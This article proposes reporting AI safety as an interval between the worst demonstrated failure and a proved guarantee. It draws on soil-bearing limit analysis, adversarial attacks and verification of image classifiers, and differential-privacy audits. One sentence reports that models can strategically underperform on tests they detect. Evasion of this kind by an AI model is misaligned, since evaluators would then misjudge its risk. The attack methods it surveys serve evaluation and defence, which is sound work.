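# Reporting AI safety properties as intervals between demonstrated failures and proven guarantees

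## What an interval safety claim says

Before AI developers release a model, they test it for unsafe behaviour and publish some of the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers assemble prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, score the model's responses, and publish the outcome in a safety report or a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The outcome is often a single number, such as the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. A model that failed 2% of its tests may fail far more often against a cleverer tester, and the 2% figure doesn't set an upper limit on that failure rate.

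An interval claim gives two bounds on the same quantity. The demonstrated bound comes from the worst failure anyone has produced, and the system is no safer than this bound. The proved bound comes from a mathematical argument, and the system is at least this safe as long as the argument's assumptions hold. The true value lies between the two. Both bounds refer to a threat model, which sets out the inputs, access, knowledge and resources that an attacker or the environment may have.

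The interval narrows when a stronger attack tightens the demonstrated bound or a sharper proof tightens the proved bound. A failed attack leaves the interval unchanged, however hard the attacker tried. Some bounds are vacuous, meaning that they rule nothing out. For example, "at least 0% accuracy" is true of every classifier.

An attack supplies the upper end of the interval for measures where higher is safer, such as robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them. It supplies the lower end for measures where lower is safer, such as privacy loss (ε), which limits how much one person's data can change the output of a training algorithm.

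| Measure | Safer when | An attack gives | A proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | higher | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Privacy loss (ε) | lower | a lower bound | an upper bound |

For example, if an attack fools a classifier on 45 of 100 test images, the classifier's robust accuracy on the set is at most 55%. If a proof shows that it is robust on 30 of the images, the interval runs from 30% to 55%.

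### A footing on clay

Civil engineers have bounded the strength of foundations from above and below for more than fifty years. For example, an engineer may want to know the pressure at which a deep bed of clay gives way under a strip footing, which is a long, rigid strip of concrete. The clay has shear strength c, the largest shear stress it can bear before it slides.

Chen and Davidson (1972), in *Bearing Capacity Determination by Limit Analysis*, state two theorems that bound the load at which soil collapses, and credit them to Drucker, Prager and Greenberg. By the lower bound theorem, if the engineer can find a distribution of stress throughout the soil that is in equilibrium, matches the conditions at the surface and nowhere exceeds the soil's strength, the true collapse load is at least the load in that distribution. By the upper bound theorem, if the engineer can find a geometrically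 possible way for the soil to slide, in which the load does work at least as fast as the sliding soil dissipates energy, the true collapse load is at most that load. *Lower and Upper Bound Solutions for Bearing Capacity* (2022) uses a shorter wording from Verruijt, in which the failure load is larger than the load of an equilibrium system and smaller than the load of a mechanism.

A simple stress field proves that the footing can carry a pressure of at least 4c. Clay of this kind yields when the largest and smallest pressures at a point differ by 2c. The stress field is divided by a vertical line down from each edge of the footing, and the calculation leaves out the clay's own weight. Outside the lines, nothing presses on the surface, so the vertical pressure is zero and the horizontal pressure can be as high as 2c. The horizontal pressures on the two sides of each line must balance, so the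 clay under the footing also has a horizontal pressure of 2c. It can therefore bear a vertical pressure 2c higher, which is 4c.

For the other end, imagine that a half-disc of clay rotates about one edge of the footing, with a radius equal to the footing's width B. The load, qB per metre of footing, acts at a distance B/2 from the pivot. The clay resists with strength c along an arc of length πB, at a distance B. Setting the two moments equal gives

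qB × B/2 = c × πB × B, so q = 2πc ≈ 6.28c.

G. Kouretzis works through this slip in CAUL OER Collective's *Some fundamentals of the bearing capacity of shallow foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 open textbook, and gets the same figure from an energy balance. The footing must fail at or below 6.28c, because at that pressure it has at least one way to fail. An engineer who designs for 4c is safe and knows that further analysis could raise the permitted pressure by at most 57%.

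Better analyses then tightened both bounds. Kouretzis replaces the half-disc with two rigid wedges and a fan-shaped zone of shearing clay between them. When the footing sinks at speed v, the wedges dissipate energy at a rate of 2cBv and the fan at πcBv, which lowers the upper bound to (2 + π)c, or 5.14c. Ludwig Prandtl published this geometry in 1920 in a paper on the hardness of plastic bodies. According to Van Baars (2016), in *100 Year Prandtl's Wedge*, Prandtl wanted to know the load that would push an object fully into a solid, and may never have realised how important his result was for foundations.

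The lower bound needed a further step, because the theorem requires a stress field for the entire soil mass and a construction like Prandtl's gives stresses only in the region around the footing. Chen and Davidson report that Shield showed Prandtl's solution to be complete, meaning that the stresses extend through the whole mass without breaking any of the conditions. This raised the proven lower bound from 4c to 5.14c, closing the gap with the upper bound.

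The upper bound required only one example of a way to fail, while the lower bound had to rule out every way of failing, which meant accounting for every point in the ground. The two bounds rarely meet exactly. In *Undrained Limit Analyses for Combined Loading of Strip Footings on Clay*, Ukritchon and colleagues (1998) studied footings on uneven clay that also bear sideways and overturning loads. They computed both bounds numerically and determined the collapse loads to within ±5%, which is accurate enough for construction.

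Both theorems describe an idealised soil, and when an assumption fails, it weakens the lower bound, which is the guarantee, more than the upper bound. Chen and Davidson call one of the assumptions, a rule for how yielding soil flows, physically questionable. For soils with internal friction, they write, an upper bound that uses the rule is still an upper bound, but lower bounds "have a less definite meaning". The difference is greater in AI, because the engineer only calculates that the soil would slip, while a tester has carried out the attack on the real system.

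### When two bounds belong together

Both bounds on the footing concerned the same clay, strip and vertical load. AI results seldom match this closely unless someone arranges it. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so a change to any of the last four changes the number even when the model stays the same. Two bounds form an interval only if they concern the same quantity and share a system version, a threat model and a scoring rule.

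The system version in an interval safety claim includes the system's settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. They observed no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The claim should also specify exactly which quantity it bounds. A model that gives a harmful answer on 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 tries, so a bound on the rate per try is not a bound on the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

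Scoring rules differ just as widely. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator to judge harm, and these will disagree about borderline answers. Kaur notes that a stricter judge produces a higher harm rate from the same behaviour.

The attack and the proof behind an interval can come from work that used different threat models. The attack must be one that the interval's threat model permits, and the proof must cover every attack that the threat model permits. For example, an attack that used only queries gives a valid demonstrated bound for a threat model that grants full access to the system's internals, since someone with full access could do the same. But a proof about swapping single words gives no guaranteed bound for a threat model in which the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt.

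When the bounds are matched, no demonstrated failure can be worse than the proof allows. If a tester produces a worse one, the proof contains an error, one of its assumptions is false, the software differs from the algorithm that the proof describes, or the two results are about different things.

### Confidence intervals and clean test runs

Test reports already contain another kind of interval, the confidence interval. It expresses sampling error, which is how far a measured rate may lie from the true rate because the sample is finite. It involves no search for the worst case and no proof about the system.

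The Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for a failure rate, based on a count of failures. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and x of them fail. For 95% confidence, the upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. If many testers repeated the test, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

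Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and then only the upper end matters. If the true failure rate is p, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With n = 1,000, the thousandth root of 0.05 is 0.99701, so the bound is 0.00299, or about 0.3%. A thousand clean answers are thus compatible with a model that fails once in every 330 or so prompts, and a service that handled a million such prompts a day could produce nearly 3,000 harmful answers daily. (Nazeri and colleagues keep the two-sided convention even when nothing fails. Their formula has 0.025 in place of 0.05 and gives 0.37% for the same run.)

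The formula can also be solved for the number of prompts needed to support a claim. Kaur, who traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, calculates that ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 clean prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. Small tests can barely distinguish one low rate from another. For example, the public test set AdvBench has 520 prompts, and a clean run on that many is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000.

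This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution of prompts, and the bound holds only for that distribution. A model might behave well except when a prompt contains an odd phrase that ordinary users type once in a million prompts. A thousand ordinary prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, and the 0.3% bound would be correct for ordinary use, but an attacker who found the phrase would succeed every time. Testing more ordinary prompts would tighten the bound but would not measure the attacker's success rate. Near-duplicate prompts break the independence assumption, since a thousand variants of ten questions amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Kaur adds that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, in which case behaviour under test is a poor sample of behaviour in use even when the prompts match.

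The two kinds of interval can therefore differ greatly for the same evidence. After 1,000 clean answers and no proof, the confidence interval for the harm rate runs from 0 to 0.3%, while the interval claim runs from 0 to 100% because nobody has produced a failure or ruled one out. The confidence interval is much more useful for estimating harm in ordinary use, but only the interval claim is justified against an attacker who chooses the prompts. If an attack or proof relies on sampling, the bound it sets also has a confidence level, which the claim should state.

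### The proposal and the main doubt

The proposal under test is that anyone making a safety claim about an AI system should state both bounds and the threat model that applies to both. A reader would then know how badly the system has failed, how badly it could still fail, and how large the unresolved gap is between the two.

The main doubt is that the proved bound may be vacuous for large models. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing verification techniques do not readily apply to large language models because the range of inputs and outputs is enormous, answers are generated randomly word by word, and the probabilities of harm are very small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, too many to check one at a time. The footing posed a similar problem because clay can slide in infinitely many ways, but the lower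 bound theorem covered them all at once. No comparable theorem is available for harmful text, partly because the engineers had an exact definition of failure, whereas Nazeri and colleagues have to treat the judge of harm as a black box.

If so, an interval claim for a large model might read "harmful answers on between 4% and 100% of attempts", with the same 100% for every model. Reporting the 100% would still be useful, because a reader who sees only the 4% may take it for an upper bound. But developers would also have a reason to replace the 100% with a lower figure, and the easiest way is to narrow the threat model until a proof becomes possible. For example, a proof that no single-synonym swap turns a refusal into a harmful answer would give a lower figure, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

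## Image classifiers: accuracy under attack and proved accuracy

Researchers who study image classifiers already produce both bounds, sometimes for the same network. They have known since at least 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. They call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each number by at most 8. Changes of this size are usually hard to see. Papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as 8/255.

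The demonstrated bound on robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no attack has made it misclassify. The proved bound, called certified accuracy, is the share for which a verifier program proves that no permitted change to the image alters the network's correct answer. The interval's width is the share of images that neither the attacks nor the verifier has settled.

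### How AutoAttack sets the demonstrated bound

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image to raise the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker calculates whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, moves every value a small step in that direction, brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the network's answer becomes wrong at any point.

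When PGD finds no adversarial example, the search may have missed one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of these failures to a fixed step size and to the standard loss. If a network gives the right answer with almost 100% confidence, the slope of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its answers. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.67% under an attack using the standard loss, and 41.16% under an attack using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

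Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each using a different loss. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the output scores, not slopes. On a model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, the four attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, in that order. The third attack broke nothing, since the model's accuracy on unaltered images was also 79.28%. The four attacks combined left an accuracy of 18.50%.

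Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The published figures were correct as upper bounds on robust accuracy, but many were poor estimates of it. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It has kept that role, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark for this purpose.

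### The RobustBench table

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under attack. It prints the AutoAttack result beside the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack on that particular model. These are five of its 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Rank and model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
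| 1. Large network trained on attacked images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | – |
| 2. The same network with an added component, MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | – |
| 92. Small network trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| 94. k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| 99. Network with ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

MeanSparse seemed to make the leading network 1.57 points more robust. That gain disappeared under a version of PGD that replaces the added component with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, which reduced the model's accuracy under attack to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, still lists the model as the most robust, at the earlier figure of 75.28%.

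The k-Winners-Take-All model's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. One more run of PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack, both already in the suite, lowered the model's measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Entry 92 is the only one with a proved accuracy. Future attacks can lower its 32.64% accuracy under attack by at most 0.4 points, or 40 images in every 10,000. The table lists no proved minimum for the leading entry, so its interval runs from 0% to 73.71%. The network with ordinary training has an interval of zero width, although nobody has proved anything about it, because attacks have already reduced its accuracy to 0%.

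### Interval bound propagation on a two-pixel image

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove that an image is safe. The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel could take and works out the range of every neuron in turn.

Most neurons in these networks do two things. They take a weighted sum of their inputs, and then they replace a negative result with zero, a step known as a ReLU. For the weighted sum, the verifier describes each range by its centre and its radius (half its width):

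new centre = weights × old centres + constant

new radius = absolute values of the weights × old radii

For the ReLU, it replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

Take a network that decides whether an image of two pixels, x and y, is "flat" or contains an "edge". It has two neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y) and b = ReLU(y − x)

The score for "edge" is a + b, and the score for "flat" is always 0.3. The network outputs the label with the higher score. If both pixels are 0.5, a and b are zero and the network correctly outputs "flat". The table shows the ranges when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05 or up to 0.1.

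| Quantity | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x − y and y − x | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| a and b | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| "Edge" score, a + b | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| "Flat" score minus "edge" score | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

With changes up to 0.05, "flat" wins by at least 0.1 across the whole range, which proves that the label can't change. With changes up to 0.1, the last range extends below zero, so the verifier can't certify the image, even though no attack could succeed. Since x − y and y − x have opposite signs, a and b can't both be positive, and the "edge" score never exceeds 0.2. Interval propagation misses this because it tracks each neuron separately. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

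### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound verification fixes this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, then b is zero, a is at most 0.2, and "flat" wins by at least 0.1. If y is larger, the same holds with a and b exchanged. The two cases cover every permitted image, so "flat" is certain to win on all of them.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check one by one. A neuron is unstable if its weighted sum could be either positive or negative within the permitted changes, and each unstable neuron may need a split, so thirty of them could require over a billion cases. Verifiers avoid most of these by calculating quick bounds for each case and splitting further only where the bounds are inconclusive. Given enough time, this kind of verifier reaches an answer for every image.

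Exact verification was practical only for very small networks until Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made it 100 to 1,000 times faster. They wrote the network as a set of linear constraints, plus a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable neuron to record whether it is on. They then used a solver to search for an image within the permitted changes that the network misclassifies. The same calculation contributes to both bounds, because any image the solver finds is an adversarial example, and a proof that no such image exists certifies the original.

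For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with changes up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. The classifier's robust accuracy was therefore exactly 95.62%, the first such figure determined for an MNIST classifier. PGD had found adversarial examples for only 4.11% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues also showed that a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 22.40% and 22.71%. The gap exists because the solver ran out of time on some images. This network classified only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly.

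Two years later, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, reported lower and upper bounds on robust error side by side for 11 combinations of network and perturbation size. They wanted to know how tight the bounds from faster verifiers could be. These verifiers replace each ReLU with a looser condition, called a relaxation, that is easier to compute with. The results below restate the paper's errors as accuracies for two MNIST networks of the same shape, with perturbations of up to 0.1.

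| | Trained on attacked images | Trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated bound | 83.75% | 85.55% |
| Proved, exact solver with a one-hour limit | 65.63% | 85.55% |
| Proved, best layer-by-layer relaxation | 38.41% | 82.76% |
| Proved, fast relaxation | 28.66% | 81.68% |

In the first column, the network stays the same and only the verifier changes, yet the proved bound ranges from 28.66% to 65.63%. An interval's width therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a wide interval may mean only that the proof method was weak. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time in their experiments and found that even the best relaxation of this type left large gaps for networks without special training.

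Unstable neurons explain much of the difference between the columns. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 neurons each. The network trained for verification averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took the solver 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on attacked images averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

### A teacher and its student

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two seven-layer networks of identical design, a teacher and a student. The teacher underwent adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered by PGD. The student was trained with a two-part loss. One part encouraged its outputs on attacked images to match the teacher's outputs on clean ones, and the other penalised the worst case calculated by interval bound propagation.

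To certify a network, Melis and colleagues first discard the images it misclassifies. They run AutoAttack on the rest, then pass the images on which the attack fails to a series of verifiers, beginning with interval propagation and ending with branch and bound. They spend at most 1,000 seconds on each image.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
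| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's interval is 0.85 points wide, and the teacher's is about 42.

The teacher's "about 0%" is based on ten images, none of which the verifiers certified within 1,000 seconds each. This is weak evidence about how many images they could certify. By the zero-failure formula, no successes in ten random trials are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and these were the first ten images, not a random sample. The teacher also fails on 58% of images under attack, so perhaps only four of the ten could have been certified at all. Zero is still the right lower end for the interval, since nobody has proved a higher figure.

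The teacher is in the same position as the two-pixel network under changes of up to 0.1, where both an attack and the proof fail. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 42% or far below it. The student's is at least 35.84%, so either could be the more robust of the two. A later section discusses the choice between them.

Training for verification lowered the student's ordinary accuracy by 19.86 points and its accuracy under attack by 5.30 points, partly because the penalty applies to an overestimate. In the two-pixel example, it would penalize an "edge" score of 0.4, which the network can't produce. The network has to leave room for errors that exist only in the verifier's arithmetic, and this limits what it can learn. This drop in accuracy adds to the one from adversarial training. Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are on average 12 points less accurate on unaltered images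 than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller on easier tasks. At 2/255, the student lost 9.46 points, and its interval ran from 65.08% to 68.39%. On MNIST with changes up to 0.3, it lost only 0.58 points and did better than its teacher under attack, at 94.64% against 93.83%. Croce and Hein similarly found in 2020 that the MNIST model that best withstood AutoAttack was one trained for verification. Computing time is another drawback. The student at 8/255 took about four and a half hours to train and ten to certify, and at 2/255 certification took three days.

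Other designs can raise the proved bound. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 for SortNet, whose structure limits how much its outputs can move when its inputs change. The teacher's demonstrated bound is 1.6 points higher, so the teacher can be at most that much more robust than SortNet.

For the large networks at the top of RobustBench, the gap is much wider. The best accuracy under attack has risen from 44.04%, for a well-known 2018 model, to 73.71%, while the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for SortNet. Some of this 33-point gap may be robustness that nobody can yet prove, and some may disappear under stronger attacks.

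### Whether certificates mislead

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Its main point is that a certificate for an input guarantees only that the network gives the same answer for nearby inputs, and that answer may be wrong. The paper gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless.

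This matters once a system is in use, because nobody supplies the true label. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog and then submits it, the system may certify that the network classifies every image close to the altered one as a dog too. The certificate is correct, but it can't show that the image was already altered.

Researchers calculate certified accuracy, by contrast, on unaltered test images with known labels, and a wrong answer never counts, so the constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. The student's 35.84% means that, for this share of the test images, no change within 8/255 produces a wrong answer. If the photographs in use resemble the test set, a similar share of them will withstand such an attacker. The objection still limits the figure's use, because an operator can't tell which incoming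 images belong to that share.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers aren't limited to the kind of change a certificate covers. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value doesn't cover rotating the image or changing a single value by half its range. If attackers can rotate the student's images as well as alter pixel values, 36.69% is still a valid upper bound, but 35.84% is no longer a valid lower bound.

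They also worry that certificates help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They recommend restricting access to people the operator trusts. This concern applies to certificates for individual inputs, whereas a single percentage for a whole test set gives an attacker little useful information.

That leaves the risk that people will misread the word "certified" and neglect other protections. Cullen and colleagues answer the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that marketing certificates as guarantees is likely to produce "security theatre" instead. They don't measure this, but it is plausible. Printing both bounds would help in the student's case, because a reader who sees 36.69% next to 35.84% learns that attacks defeat the network on more than six images in ten. It would help less where both figures are high. Melis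 and colleagues certify an MNIST network at 98.53% for changes of up to 0.1, and a reader could easily forget that the certificate doesn't cover a digit turned on its side.

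## Private training: audited and proved privacy loss

Verifiers for image classifiers have to examine each trained network, and they run out of time on large ones. Privacy proofs avoid this problem because they apply to the training algorithm, so one proof covers networks of any size.

A model can leak its training data. Language models, for example, can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. In a less ambitious attack, called membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. An algorithm that prevents membership inference also prevents the extraction of whole records, since an attacker who extracts a record knows it was in the training set.

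Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two has the extra record, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome is whatever the attacker can see, such as the finished model. At ε = 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 the limit is about 3,000 times. The term δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001, for rare outcomes that break this limit.

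The formula also limits how well an attacker can guess whether a record was included. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that if a fair coin decides whether to include the record and δ is negligible, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

An algorithm's true ε is the smallest value that satisfies the inequality for every pair of datasets and every set of outcomes. If a single pair breaks the inequality at some value, the true ε is higher than that value.

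### How noisy training earns a proved bound

At each step of ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction to move the network's parameters to fit that record better. It then moves the parameters along the average of these gradients.

DP-SGD, the standard private version of stochastic gradient descent, makes three changes. It includes each record in a batch at random, with probability q. It shrinks any per-record gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so one record can shift the sum of the gradients by at most C. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, so an observer has to detect that shift against noise σ times as large.

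The proof bounds the privacy loss from each training step and then combines these bounds. Adding up the ε values gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate network, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that better accounting proves values below 10 for the same algorithm.

Steinke and colleagues give a simple version of the result. For T steps, let

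ρ = T × ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

An attacker who guesses whether a record was included, at even odds, is then right at most this often:

1/2 + 1/2 × √((e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 3)).

With 1,000 steps, a 1% chance for a record to enter each batch and σ = 1, ρ is 0.17 and the attacker is right at most 61% of the time. This limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record and sees the model after every step.

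### An audit with invented counts

A privacy audit gives the lower bound on privacy loss. The auditor chooses a canary, a record that should leave a strong trace, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label. The auditor trains many models on the ordinary data and many others on the same data plus the canary, then measures each model's loss on the canary, which tends to be lower for models trained on it. The auditor uses a separate batch of models to choose a threshold, then guesses "present" whenever a model's loss falls below that threshold.

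The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "present" guesses among models trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share among models trained without it. Putting these rates into the definition of differential privacy and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The observed rates could be lucky. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, therefore uses the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the TPR and the upper one for the FPR. Here are invented results for 2,000 models:

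| Training data | Models | "Present" guesses | Observed rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the canary | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | at least 27.2% |
| Without the canary | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | at most 1.83% |

The observed rates suggest an ε of ln(30) = 3.4. The confidence limits on those rates give a lower bound of ln(27.2/1.83) = 2.7, with 95% confidence. If the proof gives ε ≤ 8, the interval runs from 2.7 to 8.

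The number of models also restricts how large a lower bound an audit can produce. Even if the auditor had guessed correctly for all 2,000 models, the limits would be 99.63% and 0.37%, and the lower bound would be only 5.6. To reach 8 this way, the auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind and no wrong guesses.

### Audits that caught up with the proof

Early audits left wide intervals. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, a 2021 audit gave a lower bound of less than 1, even though the auditor could see every training step and insert gradients directly. Researchers had conjectured that the true ε was much lower than the proved value.

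Nasr and colleagues showed that most of the gap came from the audits. They treated each training step as a separate trial, so two training runs supplied thousands of observations. They also used the known shape of the noise. A general-purpose audit has to observe rare outcomes to find a high ε, because it assumes nothing about the algorithm. If the auditor knows that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, common outcomes are enough to measure the distance between the curves:

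μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

Here FNR is the share of models with the canary that the auditor misses, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For the invented counts, the limits give μ = 2.09 − 0.61 = 1.48. At δ = 0.00001, this corresponds to a lower bound on ε of about 7, up from 2.7 with the same 2,000 models.

The effect on real data was similar. These are the lower bounds for one CIFAR-10 network with a proved ε of 8:

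| | General-purpose audit | Audit using the shape of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson limits | 3.63 | 5.80 |
| Bayesian estimate | 5.07 | 7.09 |

The best figure leaves an interval from 7.09 to 8, so better accounting could lower the proved value by less than one for an attacker with this much access. However, the figures in the right-hand column depend on a model of the noise, and the Bayesian ones also depend on a prior assumption about the error rates. An ordinary attack counts as a demonstrated failure without any such theory.

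The interval is also much wider for a weaker attacker. When Nasr and colleagues inserted one image at the start of training and looked only at the final model, their lower bound was about 1.6. The proven upper bound of 8 still holds against this attacker, but the lower bound of 7.09 does not, because it relied on access that this attacker lacks. Most released models expose only their final parameters or less, so the relevant interval for them is 1.6 to 8.

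### An audit that exceeded the guarantee

In 2022, Backpropagation Clipping appeared to be about 30 times more private than its best competitors. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST digits with a proved ε of 0.21. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. Their test detected the canary in 4,922 of the models trained with it and falsely detected it in 174 of the others. The true ε was therefore above 2.79, with 99.99999999% confidence.

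The audited lower bound was now above the proved upper bound because of a bug in the code. When setting the noise, the code divided by the batch size, 4,096, one time too many, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct amount made the model much less accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a smaller audit of 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They knew of two earlier privacy implementations with very similar mistakes.

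A weak audit misses smaller errors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately added too little noise to an algorithm with a claimed ε of 1.27. Their audit detected the fault once the true ε reached 1.57, while the general-purpose audits still missed it at 2.17. An audited value below the proved one is therefore only weak evidence that the code is correct, especially when the interval between them is wide.

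### A filter that removes unusual records

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that reduced the audited ε almost to zero but left the proved ε unchanged. After each pass through the data, the filter scores every remaining record by the largest entry in its gradient and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of the MNIST training set and 10% of CIFAR-10's.

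The proof still holds because each score depends only on the record itself and the noisy model. If two datasets differ by one canary and that canary isn't among the top five in its class, the filter drops the same records from both, so they still differ only by the canary. If the canary is among the top five, the filter drops it and keeps one other record that it would otherwise have removed, so the datasets then differ only by that record. In both cases the filtered datasets differ by at most one record, so the usual accounting applies to the next step.

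These are the audited values for MNIST with a proved ε of 10 and an auditor who sees only the final model:

| Canary | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the classifier | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the data's least varied direction | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these experiments. The interval widened because its lower end fell while its upper end stayed at 10.

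Modi and colleagues offer two explanations. Either the filtered algorithm's true ε is smaller than the theory predicts, or the existing audits have a "blind spot" and researchers need new ones.

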